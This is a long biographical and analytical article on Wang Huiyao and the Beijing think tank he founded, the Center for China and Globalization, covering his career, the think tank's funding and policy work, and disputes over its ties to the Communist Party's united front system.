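# Wang Huiyao: Career of the Founder of the Center for China and Globalization

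## Education, trade work and years abroad

Wang Huiyao, who goes by Henry Wang in English, is a former Chinese trade official and business executive. In 2008 he founded the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank registered as non-governmental, and he still heads it. Born in 1958, he grew up in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, and spent about nine years studying in Canada and working for Canadian employers before returning to China to do business. He draws on his experience in both countries to advise Chinese officials on dealing with the outside world and to explain Chinese positions to Western audiences. He argues to both groups for globalization and for exchange between China and the United States.

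In 2015 Wang became a counselor, or outside adviser, to the State Council, China's cabinet, which the premier heads. Optica's *Huiyao Wang*, a later speaker biography, describes him as a former counselor. He has also been a vice chairman of the Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA), a body for returnees, Chinese people who studied or worked abroad and came back. The Communist Party's United Front Work Department, which cultivates ties with people and groups outside the party in China and abroad, supervises the WRSA. Wang also promotes Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and business people of different countries.

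### From a Sichuan village to the trade ministry

Wang was in the first class to enter Chinese universities by examination after the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76. The authorities had suspended the entrance examination in 1966 and filled university places by recommendation, in practice with workers, farmers and soldiers, whatever their academic record. They also sent at least 16 million young people from city schools, including Wang, to live in villages. He told China Daily for *Class of '77 revels in memories of event that changed lives* (2017) that he lived in a thatched cottage without electricity some 30 kilometers from Chengdu, worked from five in the morning until ten at night, and taught himself English from radio programs. He had been there for almost a year and a half when the village loudspeakers announced in October 1977 that the examination would return in December.

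He passed, and in March 1978 he left for Guangzhou, where he spent four years studying for a degree in English and American literature at what is now Guangdong University of Foreign Studies.

His first job, in 1982, was at the Ministry of Foreign Economic Relations and Trade, a predecessor of today's Ministry of Commerce. He was in his mid-twenties, stayed for about two years, and was most likely a junior official in an office that dealt with Chinese companies' business abroad. China Vitae's *Wang Huiyao* (2006), an entry in an online directory of prominent Chinese figures, gives his title as international liaison officer, and Chinese Wikipedia's *王辉耀* lists him as a staff official in the ministry's department for international economic cooperation. Some later biographies make the job sound more senior. Munk Debates' *Huiyao Wang*, a speaker page from a Canadian debate series, describes him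 as "overseeing the international expansion of Chinese companies", and Global Solutions Initiative's *Henry (Huiyao) WANG* says he was "once in charge" of that work.

### Canada and the business posts

Wang described the next decade to China Trade News (2013), a Chinese business newspaper. He resigned from the ministry in 1984 to take a master's degree in business administration (MBA) in Canada, among the first students from mainland China to do so. He studied at the University of Windsor, in Ontario, and Munk Debates dates the degree to 1985. He then became a doctoral student at the University of Western Ontario's business school, the first from China by his account. Chinese Wikipedia says he returned to the ministry in 1985, between the two courses, which is hard to reconcile with his resignation the year before.

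From the mid-1980s his studies gave way to business. The two fullest chronologies agree on the outline, though not on every date.

| Post | Dates in China Vitae | Wang's account in China Trade News |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign trade ministry | 1982–1984 | Left in 1984 |
| Financial adviser, Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce | 1986–1987 | No mention |
| SNC-Lavalin | 1987–1990 | Joined in 1988 |
| Trade representative in Hong Kong | 1990–1993 | 1990–1993 |
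| Vice president, AMEC, Asian branch | 1993–1996 | No mention |
| Chairman, AEA International Business Consulting | From 1996 | Founded three companies, without names or dates |

SNC-Lavalin was a large Canadian engineering and project management company. Selling abroad for such a firm means learning early which governments and utilities plan to build, finding local partners, and putting together a bid with the financing the client will need. Wang recalled that he won the job against strong competition, rose within a year to manage international marketing, and was the company's first senior manager of Chinese origin. China Vitae also places him in the international marketing department, in Montreal. Later biographies, such as the one published by the National Press Foundation, an American organization that trains journalists, give him the grander title of Asia director. Asia may simply have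 been the region he covered.

In 1990 Wang moved from corporate sales to government trade promotion. He said that he beat several hundred candidates to become Quebec's chief trade representative in Hong Kong, a post that also covered mainland China. Quebec, like some other Canadian provinces, keeps its own offices abroad to help local firms find buyers and partners and to attract investment. Hong Kong was then a British colony and a main point of entry for foreign firms seeking business on the mainland, so Wang's Chinese and his experience in a Beijing ministry were clearly useful. China Vitae lists his employer as the "Commission for Canada", which would put him in the federal mission. Wang's own account and the later biographies name Quebec, which is more likely.

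Wang was next a vice president at AMEC-Agra, another engineering and project management group. Sources disagree about where he was based. The National Press Foundation places the job in Canada, China Vitae places it in the company's Asian branch, and Chinese Wikipedia lists him as president for China. An Asian posting fits the chronology better, since Wang had by then returned to China. He told China Trade News that after his return he took part in the international financing and project management of the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze, though he did not link this work to AMEC. According to China Vitae, his consulting clients in the mid-1990s included General Electric, Siemens, ABB and Alstom, all makers of power equipment.

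The source for Wang's business posts is independent of CCG, but probably not of Wang himself. Wen Wei Publishing, which compiled a who's who of Chinese leaders, supplied the material for the China Vitae entry. The entry was last revised in June 2006, two years before CCG existed, so CCG cannot have written it. Wang may well have supplied some of the material. The entry lists the news organizations that had interviewed him and notes that in 1999 he was the first mainland-born Chinese on the cover of a Canadian national business magazine. Such details usually come from the subject.

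### Return to China

Wang dates his return to 1993. He told China Trade News that three decisions by Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, had changed his life: restoring the entrance examination, letting students go abroad, and touring southern China in 1992 to restart market reforms. He gave up the Hong Kong post the year after that tour. China Daily puts the return in the "mid-1990s" and links it to his starting several businesses. Both dates can be right if he came back in 1993 to work for AMEC and started his own business around 1996, when, according to China Vitae, he founded AEA.

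People with his background were scarce. China had allowed study abroad on a large scale since 1978, but most of those who left stayed away. *China's Competition for Global Talents* (Wang, 2012) reproduces official figures showing that about 270,000 students had gone abroad by 1996 and 89,000 had come back, or 33 percent. By 2010 the totals were 1.9 million and 632,000. The share was again about a third, after a fall to 24 percent in 2004, but the number of returnees had grown sevenfold. These percentages somewhat understate the tendency to return, because students still enrolled abroad count among those who left. The loss was much heavier among the most highly trained. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that more than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in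 science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later.

Those who did return brought skills and connections that the reform economy could not easily get otherwise. Foreign companies wanted managers who understood both the company's procedures and Chinese officials, while Chinese companies wanted technology and contacts abroad. Dai (2010), in a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, found that returnee entrepreneurs played a significant part in technology transfer. Their firms moved into international business earlier than firms whose founders had not been abroad, and performed better in high-tech industries. This does not quite prove that time abroad made the difference, since people who win places at foreign universities may already be more able or better connected. But it helps explain why the Chinese government ran programs to recruit returnees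 from 2006 onward.

Wang focused his work on returnees. He told China Trade News that he had come home to draw more overseas students back to start businesses and to contribute ideas on public policy, especially on how China uses talented people. He entered policy work partly through universities. According to Chinese Wikipedia, he taught international business part-time, first at Peking University from 2000 to 2003 and then, until 2006, to executives at the Hong Kong campus of Western Ontario's business school. Other returnees were making a similar move, and Cheng Li observed in *China's New Think Tanks* that more and more of them were using think tanks as a way back into the Chinese political establishment.

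### The doctorate

Western hosts routinely introduce Wang as Dr. Wang, but his biographies disagree on which university awarded the doctorate. Many of them are also not independent sources. Wilson Center's *Huiyao Wang*, the Global Solutions Initiative page and the biography from CKGSB, a business school in China, all describe CCG in almost identical words as a leading, or the leading, Chinese non-government think tank, most likely because CCG supplied the text.

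Accounts of his doctorate differ. The National Press Foundation and CKGSB biographies mention graduate study at the universities of Windsor, Western Ontario and Manchester, then a single doctorate in international management, but do not link it to any one of them. Munk Debates credits one PhD to Western Ontario and Manchester together. The Wilson Center text states only that he "pursued PhD studies" at both. Chinese Wikipedia lists two doctorates, one from Western Ontario, where he enrolled in 1986, and another from Manchester, which it dates 2006 to 2009.

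Chinese Wikipedia cites China Vitae for both degrees, but the China Vitae entry supports neither. It lists Wang only as having "attended" doctoral programs at Western Ontario and Harvard, and does not mention Manchester. In 2013, Wang said he had been a doctoral student at Western Ontario but did not claim to have finished. He also described taking a course for senior executives at Harvard Business School, which China Vitae may have recorded as a doctoral program.

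The simplest reading is that Wang began a doctorate in Canada in the 1980s, left it for business, and earned the degree at Manchester about twenty years later. That would explain why a 2006 biography lists no doctorate while a 2010 Brookings paper calls him Dr. Wang. But this is an inference, as none of these biographies cites a record from either university, and the Manchester dates come only from Chinese Wikipedia. Wang also didn't mention Manchester in the 2013 interview, though he was asked about his first years abroad.

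### Fellowships in the West

Wang's research fellowships are easier to confirm, partly because some host institutions left dated records. The fellowships all date from after he founded CCG.

Wang's best-documented post abroad was at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings' *China's New Talent Policy in a Global Context* (2010) announced a panel for September 20, 2010, with Wang and Denis F. Simon of Penn State among the panelists. A notice from Penn State's School of International Affairs, *Dr. Denis F. Simon speaks on China's talent pool at the Brookings* (2010), names Wang as a visiting fellow at Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center. That November, Brookings published Wang's *China's National Talent Plan* (2010), a paper on the Chinese government's plan to build a highly skilled workforce by 2020. Wang described the government plan as China's first comprehensive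 national plan of its kind.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, which researches Canada's relations with Asia, listed him as a senior fellow in May 2012, when it published the report on global talent. Wang argued there that China had an enormous number of educated people but too few with internationally competitive skills, and that it had relied too much on recruiting foreigners for short stays. He noted that the authorities had approved permanent residence for only 686 foreigners between August 2004 and August 2007. He proposed making long-term residence easier and opening a path to citizenship, much as Canada and the United States do.

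The evidence for his fellowship at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government is thinner. Chinese Wikipedia dates it to 2011–2013 but gives no source for the years. An undated United Nations author page, *Huiyao Wang*, calls him a senior fellow there. He also listed the school as an affiliation in *The role of returnees in business*, a research review he wrote with Duan and two other colleagues at British universities. In May 2013, China Trade News called him a visiting scholar at Harvard. It seems safe to say that he had a position at the university around then, but his exact title and dates are less certain.

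These stays led Wang to study think tanks as well as returnees. Cheng Li, who also worked at Brookings, wrote in *The Power of Ideas* (2017) that Wang's articles and books about American think tanks rest largely on his time at Harvard and Brookings. CCG was already running by 2010, so this experience cannot have inspired its founding, but it came early enough to influence how Wang built it up.

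## How the Center for China and Globalization was built and how it works

Wang and Mabel Lu Miao founded CCG in Beijing in 2008. Miao, also from Chengdu, holds a doctorate from Beijing Normal University and has studied contemporary Chinese literature, returnees and think tanks. She is CCG's secretary-general and has written or edited many of its English-language books with Wang.

CCG first studied how China attracts and uses talented people, the subject that had drawn Wang into policy work. In a 2018 article on the broader shortcomings of Chinese think tanks, its founders, Wang and Miao, noted that only seven of the world's top 100 think tanks were Chinese, and none ranked in the top 30. They added that Chinese think tanks had failed to get China's views across abroad, even on Chinese projects such as the Belt and Road Initiative, which builds infrastructure overseas. Wang and Miao wrote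 this ten years after founding CCG, so it may reflect what CCG had become more than what they had in mind in 2008.

### Growth and reputation

CCG was founded earlier than almost all the other prominent Chinese think tanks covered in *Think tanks with Chinese characteristics* (2023). Those date from after 2013, when the party leadership began calling for more think tanks. By 2016 CCG had nearly 100 full-time staff and researchers. CCG gives much the same figure in a later, undated profile, which also lists branches in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Either the staff had stopped growing or CCG had not updated the figure.

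CCG's best-known credential is its place in the University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index. Devex's *Center for China and Globalization (CCG)*, a profile in CCG's own words, puts it 92nd in the 2017 edition. It rose to 64th in the 2020 edition, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China Globalization Think Tank Foundation* (2024). In *The Center for China and Globalization 10 years on*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, Cortes Ybañez (2018) called CCG the first Chinese research organization on the list. That is wrong, since Wang and Miao themselves counted seven. CCG claims only to have been the first *independent* Chinese think tank in the top 100.

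The index relied on nominations and votes from people in and around the think tank world, so it measured reputation rather than influence on policy. The Unirule Institute of Economics, a private Beijing think tank that favored market reforms, regularly did well in the index, but the authorities forced it to close in 2019.

CCG also has special consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council, which lets a non-governmental organization attend UN meetings and submit statements. The Beijing government describes CCG as the first Chinese think tank to receive this status.

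### Registration and money

In China, "non-governmental" describes a think tank's legal form and payroll more than its freedom from the state. In *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a report for the German research institute MERICS, Grünberg and Stec (2024) divide Chinese think tanks into official ones within party or government bodies, semi-official ones within universities or other public organizations, and "civil" ones such as CCG. A civil think tank has no public parent body, keeps its staff off the state payroll and raises its own money. Wuthnow and Chen (2020), in *China's 'New-Type' Private Think Tanks*, cite three Chinese counts in which civil think tanks make up between 5 and 8 percent of the total.

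Civil think tanks still answer to the state. According to MERICS, they must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and, under rules from 2017, accept a second supervisor, either a government unit working in their field or the Federation of Social Science. This supervisor reviews their seminars, personnel, foreign exchanges, party building and "ideological and political work". A think tank that loses its supervisor can lose its registration.

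Sources disagree about who supervises CCG. Xu (2023), in *The Evolution of China's Foreign Talent Policy*, writes that CCG registered under the United Front Work Department, whereas MERICS calls it private and finds only "possible links" to the department. Chinese classifications also vary, and Jamestown Foundation's *Building Think Tanks with Chinese Characteristics* describes a nearly official Chinese directory that placed CCG among the semi-official think tanks.

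Wu (2025) concludes in *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* that Chinese foreign policy think tanks have little political autonomy, even when they present themselves as non-governmental, so the label probably matters less than the limits they all share. Wu describes them as having "guided autonomy", meaning that they can advise, but the party remains in command of diplomacy.

CCG says on its website that it is funded by donations and grants from Chinese private companies and multinational corporations, and that it is not an organ of the party or the government. Xu's account broadly supports the claim about funding. Drawing on a 2017 CCG publication, Xu found that most of the funding came from companies and that most of CCG's vice presidents came from large enterprises. But outsiders cannot check the accounts. Wuthnow and Chen note that Chinese think tanks, unlike American ones, have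 no duty to disclose their budgets or main funders.

CCG also earns some income from services. When the American news company Semafor started a China business forum with CCG in 2023, it said it would pay CCG for local administration. According to Xu, CCG has also carried out dozens of talent policy projects directly for ministries and local governments, but Xu does not say whether these clients paid. If they did, some of CCG's fees came from public money, even if it receives no government grants.

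### Getting ideas to officials

CCG studies migration and talent, trade and investment, Chinese companies abroad, and relations with the United States. Getting its research to decision-makers is harder for CCG than for a state institute, because private think tanks mostly cannot send internal reports through the confidential government channels that official ones use. They depend instead on invitations from officials, personal contacts and press coverage.

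A senior official who reads a report may write a comment in the margin, called a *pishi*. The official can use the comment to approve an idea, pass it to a ministry or ask for more research. Think tanks compete for these comments as proof that someone important has read their reports. One of Wuthnow and Chen's interviewees said scholars at his institute could receive about $10,000 for a report with a comment from a member of the Politburo, the party's top leadership.

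CCG makes up for its weak formal access partly through its leaders' connections. Wang's appointment as a State Council counselor gave him a personal route to officials. He Yafei, a former vice foreign minister, has co-chaired CCG's strategic advisory board. Xu found that most of CCG's founders and council members had worked for or had links to the Chinese government or international organizations.

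### An example: permanent residence for foreigners

CCG's work on residence permits is the best-documented case of its policy research. China had offered foreigners permanent residence under formal rules since 2004, but the requirements on job rank, investment and academic position were so strict that no more than 5,000 people had obtained it by March 2015. Wang had argued in his 2012 report on global talent that China should make long-term residence easier to obtain.

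CCG then studied two possible changes for Zhongguancun, Beijing's main high-tech district: easier entry and exit rules, and a points system for permanent residence. A points system scores applicants on several criteria, so someone without a senior title can still qualify. Xu lists this research among the projects CCG did directly for ministries and local governments.

The Ministry of Public Security issued 20 measures on entry and residence to support innovation in Beijing, and these took effect on March 1, 2016. They included a fast track for highly qualified foreigners and authorized the city to design a points system for other foreigners, such as technical staff and members of start-up teams. Zhongguancun was the first district to use a points system.

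That same month Wang attended the annual sessions of China's legislature and political advisory body as a State Council counselor. He promoted the changes in an interview with Huanqiu, a website under the party newspaper People's Daily, as part of a series that CCG co-produced. He said the new measures showed that China was building a talent system that could compete internationally, and he called for opening it further. Also in 2016, leaders of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, visited CCG to consult it about setting up a national immigration administration, which China created in 2018.

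The fast track in Zhongguancun had modest results, producing 468 permanent residence permits by July 2018. The first recipients, in March 2016, were all ethnic Chinese and included executives at the electronics companies Lenovo and Xiaomi. The change may therefore at first have helped returnees with foreign passports more than other foreigners. In 2017 Beijing extended the points system to service industries in two more districts.

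Xu accepts that some of these policies related to CCG's advice but calls the degree of its influence unclear, which seems right. CCG had worked on the policies that the government adopted, and the planning agency's visit shows that officials wanted its views. But officials also had their own reasons to act, and CCG was probably adding support to changes already under way. The government had made Zhongguancun a special zone for recruiting talent in 2010, and the State Council's own office for overseas Chinese had published an article calling the Chinese permit the hardest in the world to get.

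The campaign also drew attacks from nationalists in China. When the Ministry of Justice published draft rules in 2020 with new routes to permanent residence, they attacked the plan, and Wang for supporting it. They attacked CCG again in October 2025, after it praised a new visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology.

### Forums, visits and books for foreign readers

MERICS judges that CCG concentrates on outreach rather than research. The Beijing government says CCG holds over 100 events a year, from large forums to lunches and press conferences, where Chinese officials, scholars and executives meet foreign diplomats and business people. Miao also founded CCG's Global Young Leaders Dialogue, which takes young foreign professionals around China. In August 2021, China's leader, Xi Jinping, replied to a letter from its participants, a sign that the top leadership saw value in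 this kind of work.

CCG also conducts Track II diplomacy abroad. Its representatives regularly visit Brussels. During the pandemic, when most such trips stopped, CCG stayed visible there as the partner in an exchange program between European and Chinese think tanks, which included online meetings and in-person events. On a US trip in 2018, Wang visited the Council on Foreign Relations, the Heritage Foundation and the Asia Society, but a dispute over his party ties overshadowed the trip.

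Such meetings are useful to both sides because nobody there commits a government to anything. According to MERICS, CCG explains Beijing's positions, looks for shared interests and tests ideas on foreign listeners. If the listeners dislike an idea, China has not formally proposed it. The Europeans get a more flexible conversation than Chinese officials usually offer. MERICS values the channel but warns Europeans that CCG promotes official narratives and that its independence is ambiguous.

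At a CCG seminar in October 2023, prominent Chinese scholars complained of ever stricter approval procedures for traveling abroad or meeting foreigners. They also said that pressure to repeat official messages made it harder to persuade people abroad.

Wang and Miao have published a series of books in English for readers abroad, including collections of essays by foreign ambassadors and business leaders in China. Wang also writes opinion pieces for The New York Times and the Financial Times. CCG hosts The East is Read, an English newsletter that draws mainly on sources from mainland China. Zichen Wang, who founded another newsletter, *Pekingnology*, while working for the state news agency Xinhua, joined CCG in 2022 to run its international communications and became a deputy secretary-general in December 2025.

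### Wang's case for globalization

Wang has made his argument at prominent international forums. At the Munk Debates in Toronto in May 2019, he and Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat, opposed the motion that China was a threat to the liberal international order. H. R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser, and the China analyst Michael Pillsbury spoke for it. Wang has also appeared at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. His World Economic Forum profile lists him on the steering committee of the Paris Peace Forum, which brings governments and private organizations together on global problems.

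The 2012 report dealt with the movement of people, and during the pandemic Wang turned to trade and supply chains. According to Research Features, a magazine that presents researchers' work to general readers, he and CCG held at the time that talk of deglobalization had been growing since the 2008 financial crisis, but that the world economy was too interconnected for nationalism to pull it apart and could not recover without China. In a 2020 article for the Asia Europe Journal, Wang and Miao argued that China and the European Union still had plenty of room to cooperate, although relations were getting worse.

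He gave a fuller version in September 2026 to John Vandaele for *Competition is fine, but let's do it Olympic-style*, in the Belgian magazine MO*. Wang said China did well out of globalization because it promotes officials on results, plans for the long term and has a hard-working population that values education. He added that it had a huge home market to offer foreign investors when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), and that this helped to lift 800 million people out of poverty. That figure usually covers the four decades after 1978, so much of the fall in poverty came before China joined the WTO in 2001.

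Wang then said that the rest of the world benefits because China is the largest trading partner of 140 countries and its affordable goods hold down inflation. He called these benefits "global public goods" and added that China had become the second-largest donor to the United Nations and had given the World Health Organization an extra $500 million after the United States withdrew.

Vandaele objected that China runs large trade surpluses, that its companies need less and less from European suppliers, and that Volkswagen is investing in China while cutting jobs in Germany. Wang first described these as the concerns of "our foreign friends", then conceded that Vandaele had a point, since China had moved from clothes and shoes into advanced products. Cheap shoes mostly competed with industries that rich countries had already begun to give up, but cars and machinery compete with industries they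 want to keep, and low prices do little to make up for the jobs people lose there.

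## Government posts and the dispute over independence

Wang makes this case abroad as the head of a non-governmental think tank. In China he has held at least seven posts in bodies that belong to the government or follow the Communist Party's lead. Full dates are available for only a few of these posts, and it is unclear whether he still holds any of them.

| Post | Body behind it | Known dates | Current? |
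|---|---|---|---|
| Counselor to the State Council | China's cabinet | Appointed February 2015 | No |
| Vice chairman, later honorary, of the China Association for International Economic Cooperation | Ministry of Commerce | Listed in 2013 | Unclear |
| Vice chairman of the WRSA | United Front Work Department | In post in May 2018 | No |
| Standing director of the China Overseas Friendship Association | United Front Work Department | Listed in 2013 | Unclear |
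| Adviser to the United Front Work Department | Communist Party | In his Chinese biography until 2018 | Apparently not |
| Central committee member of the Jiusan Society | Minor party under Communist leadership | No firm dates | Possibly |
| Founding director of the South China Global Talent Institute | Recruitment program of the party's Organization Department | From late 2012 | Unclear |

The Jiusan Society is one of eight minor parties that China permits, and its members are mostly scientists and academics. One bureau of the United Front Work Department uses the name China Overseas Friendship Association with outsiders, so a seat on the association's board is a closer tie to the department than a post in the WRSA.

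The South China Global Talent Institute in Guangzhou is closest to Wang's subject. It opened as part of a service center for the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Organization Department, the party body in charge of personnel, launched in 2008 to recruit scientists and entrepreneurs from abroad. The institute worked with CCG, and its projects included advice on improving the plan and China's permanent residence system.

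### What a counselor does

Premier Li Keqiang appointed Wang a counselor to the State Council in February 2015. The counselors, who have their own office, study policy questions, comment on proposals and send recommendations to senior officials. They do not vote on policy or run ministries, and officials can ignore their advice. The posts have traditionally gone mostly to prominent people outside the Communist Party, so Wang's membership in the Jiusan Society did not disqualify him.

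The title gave Wang a route to officials and lent weight to his public arguments. In February 2017 the counselors' office carried his views on its English website, under a headline about China's base for choosing talent growing from 1.3 billion people, its own population, to 7 billion, the world's. He had been making that argument for years. A counselor probably has the most influence on a subject like this, where he has expertise and ministries are already considering a change.

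Wang no longer holds the post. The counselors' office still had a member page for him in October 2019. China Media Project's *Seeking China's New Narratives* (2021) called him a State Council advisor in July, but Taipei Times (2021) called him a former one in late August, as did later speaker biographies. He most likely left in 2020 or the first half of 2021, perhaps at the end of a five-year term.

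### The Wilson Center panel

The argument over Wang's independence mixes up three separate questions: whether he and CCG belong to party-led bodies, whether they depend on the party for money, and whether they are free to contradict it. American critics began with his affiliations.

In May 2018 the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute set up by Congress, invited Wang to join a panel on Chinese influence operations. Marco Rubio, a Republican senator who then chaired the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, wrote to the center and asked it to disclose Wang's affiliation with the United Front Work Department. Without that disclosure, the audience might not have known that a speaker on Chinese influence abroad had ties to the department best known for it.

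Wang did not appear on the panel. Axios' *Semafor's China problem* (2023) reports that he withdrew, but China Media Project describes him as dropped from the list. He visited other American institutions on the same trip. Two days after the panel, Parello-Plesner, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, published *Raising the Red Flag: The Curious Case of Mr. Wang and the United Front* (2018).

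After Foreign Policy reported on Rubio's letter, CCG replied on its website that the magazine had not accurately described how nonprofits work in China. CCG acknowledged that Wang was a vice chairman of the WRSA and discussed the registration rules for Chinese think tanks. This was a reasonable point, since an organization that needs official permission to exist will find it hard to avoid party-led bodies altogether. But Rubio had asked about Wang's own role, and both CCG and Wang denied any affiliation with the department.

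Wang's biography on CCG's website contradicted that denial. Axios found that the Chinese version had listed him as an adviser to the United Front Work Department, while the English version had not. He deleted the line from the Chinese version after Foreign Policy reported the affiliation. According to people who spoke to Axios, some of his American contacts also said that he had denied it. Wang may have considered the role honorary, and many prominent returnees probably have similar ones, but that would not explain why the English version omitted it.

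The episode did little lasting damage to his access in the United States. The Hudson Institute included him in an event on US–China trade that September. He visited the Wilson Center itself in 2019 and spoke at one of its online panels in October 2020.

In 2021 Wang was due to speak at a public diplomacy summit in Beijing, organized by an association that China's Foreign Ministry had founded. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Top California Democrat and Think-Tank Titans Slated to Attend Chinese Communist Diplomacy* (2021), scholars from Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Wilson Center were also on the program. Rubio called such meetings influence operations. Earlier that year, CIA director William Burns had told senators that, as president of Carnegie, he ended its relationship with a different Chinese-linked foundation over similar concerns.

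### What united front membership means

Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, explained why such affiliations matter even when a person's public statements are moderate. In *The party speaks for you* (The Strategist, 2020), a summary of a longer report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, he described the united front as a coalition the party assembles from groups outside its ranks. The party recruits prominent people from business, science, religion and ethnic minorities, then claims the right to speak for those groups. Joske warned that foreign diplomats tend to see this only as ordinary public diplomacy and miss the covert work that can accompany it.

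Wang fits part of this description, because he was a senior figure in the main association for returnees, one of the groups the party wants to keep close. Axios quotes Joske calling him an adviser to the United Front Work Department and "an important figure in the development of China's talent recruitment strategy". Axios dates the passage to 2018, though it probably comes from the June 2020 report. Wang's post at the Guangzhou institute and CCG's projects for ministries support the point about recruitment.

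These facts do not show that Wang took part in anything covert. Joske's most serious examples are interference in elections and legislatures, secret transfers of technology, and pressure on students abroad. The evidence about Wang concerns open advice on migration and talent, and a biography that gave foreigners less information than Chinese readers. The omission is a good reason to require disclosure when he speaks, but a much weaker reason to treat everything he says as an instruction from the party.

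### CCG's changing account of its founding

Wang's personal affiliations are well established, but CCG's are less clear, partly because CCG has given two accounts of how it began. In an October 2015 press release about a report on climate policy, CCG named the WRSA's Advice and Suggestion Committee and the China Professional Committee for International Talents as the two bodies that had initiated it.

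Axios asked CCG about this statement in March 2023. A spokesperson said that staff had "incorrectly" described the founding, that two individuals had founded CCG, and that the WRSA had never led, overseen, regulated or financed it. CCG repeated the denial at the end of that month in a post called "Facts about CCG". CCG said there that private think tanks face strict legal requirements and that its staff had thought it best to mention the most plausible link to an established organization. It also said Wang's role in the WRSA was advisory and not a job.

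The explanation is believable, because a link to the WRSA, which is more than a century old, would reassure Chinese officials and hosts. A small private organization had good reason to exaggerate one. But CCG made each statement at a time when it was useful. In 2015 the link offered protection in China, and by 2023 it had become an embarrassment abroad. If the correction is true, CCG gave Chinese readers a false account of its origins in at least one official release, seven years after its founding, while its founders were still in charge.

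The correction is also incomplete. The WRSA is older than both the Communist Party and the People's Republic, as CCG pointed out, but that does not show who supervises it now. CCG's explanation about a century-old organization also does not fit the second body in the press release, which appears to be a Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security committee based at CCG. CCG has also listed itself as a research facility of the party's national group for coordinating talent policy and as a member of a Belt and Road think tank alliance that the party's International Department coordinates.

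Such memberships do not make CCG a government office. In May 2024 MERICS called CCG "private, without official governmental affiliation", which supports CCG's account of its legal status, though Xu says it registered under the United Front Work Department. A registration record naming CCG's supervising body would resolve much of the dispute. Without one, CCG is most fairly described as a private organization with several official ties, whose founder had personal ties to the party's united front system.

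### The Semafor partnership and the question of money

Axios was looking into CCG because Semafor, then five months old, had just announced a China business forum with CCG. *Semafor launches ‘China and Global Business’ platform* (Smith, 2023) described plans for a first meeting in New York in June and a larger one in Beijing in October. The forum's advisory board had ten Chinese members, including a former commerce minister, a former ambassador to the United States, and Wang.

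Axios objected that CCG and Wang had a record of misleading Western audiences about their party ties, and that Semafor had not explained how it would disclose those ties to its own audience. Washington Free Beacon's *Semafor Is Paying a CCP Front Group To Promote Its China Initiative* (2023) went further and called CCG a front for the party. It counted at least two Communist Party members on the board and three organizations from the united front system. Michael Sobolik of the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, told the Free Beacon that such partnerships offered money but also brought exposure to party influence.

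Semafor's chief executive, Justin Smith, published the forum's terms in a letter. Corporate sponsors would pay for the event, neither the Chinese partners nor the Chinese government would contribute, and Semafor would keep full editorial and commercial control. He added that Semafor was not "under the illusion" that local groups in China operate independently of the party. Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog, quoted another part of the letter, which said that Chinese law requires foreign news organizations to work with local partners on such events. CCG and the China Public Diplomacy Association, which is under the Foreign Ministry, would obtain the approvals and send formal invitations to Chinese speakers and guests.

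These terms largely remove the worry that Chinese money would buy favorable coverage, because Semafor paid CCG. They are less reassuring about access, since a partner that obtains the permits and invites the speakers can affect who appears on stage without seeing an article. Replacing CCG would not have solved this problem, because any foreign news company holding such an event in China would face it. Naming the partners would at least have helped the audience judge what they heard, and Axios was right to press Semafor to disclose them.

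There is little evidence that the party controls CCG through money. Neither Axios nor the Free Beacon identified a party or government body that pays its running costs, though outsiders cannot check the accounts. Private donors would not guarantee independence, since companies in China need officials' goodwill and have little reason to pay for research that angers them.

### Attacks from nationalists in China

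Wang's Chinese critics accuse him of serving foreigners. The Economist reported that people online attacked him as a traitor for supporting the 2020 draft rules on permanent residence. He was defending a ministry's proposal, so the attacks are evidence of conflict with nationalists more than with the government.

An event in July 2021 is a better test of how much criticism CCG can allow. CCG was launching *I Talk About China to the World*, a book by Wang and Miao on explaining China to foreigners. Chu Yin, a professor at the University of International Relations in Beijing, warned at the launch against running propaganda abroad as if it were aimed at people in China. Chu argued that this caused misunderstanding, made China's case look unprofessional and could backfire. Dong Guanpeng, of the Communication University of China, complained that China "talks too much and listens too little". He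 said much of what it put out failed to earn trust and sometimes made foreigners more afraid.

China Media Project found the discussion more nuanced than most official writing on the subject, but noted that Chu did not address the political causes, in particular a media system that rewards people for repeating official lines. The speakers wanted China to be more persuasive, and in CCG's published summary, none of the four China Media Project covered questioned the policies China was trying to explain. One of them, Huang Rihan of Huaqiao University, spoke of "malicious smears" by hostile Western forces and praised CCG for creating a positive image of China.

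Some online commentators attacked both Chu and CCG even for this. Taipei Times reported that media posts about the event then began to disappear, but it is not clear who removed them. Bloomberg's *How China's ultra-loyal, nationalist web users silence Beijing's critics* (2021) describes how nationalist users harass people they consider disloyal and press officials and websites to censor them. Whoever removed the posts may therefore have been responding to complaints, without an order from senior officials. In either case, people at a CCG event could criticize how the government communicates, but could not count on the criticism staying online.

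CCG kept holding such discussions, and scholars again criticized official practice at its October 2023 seminar. This suggests real room to argue about methods, especially where officials want better results. But none of these episodes shows Wang publicly opposing a settled decision of the party leadership. The forced closure of Unirule in 2019 gave every private think tank in Beijing a reason to be careful.

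The most recent attack followed a government plan to attract young scientists with a new K visa. Announced in August 2025, the visa would let young foreign graduates in science and technology make short visits without an invitation from a Chinese organization. Few people seemed to notice until late September, a few days before the visa was due to start, when anger spread on the social media site Weibo, according to The Diplomat's *China Wants to Attract More Young Foreign Talent. Nationalists Don’t* (2025). Critics said foreigners would take jobs while young Chinese were struggling to find work, and many posts were openly racist about Indians.

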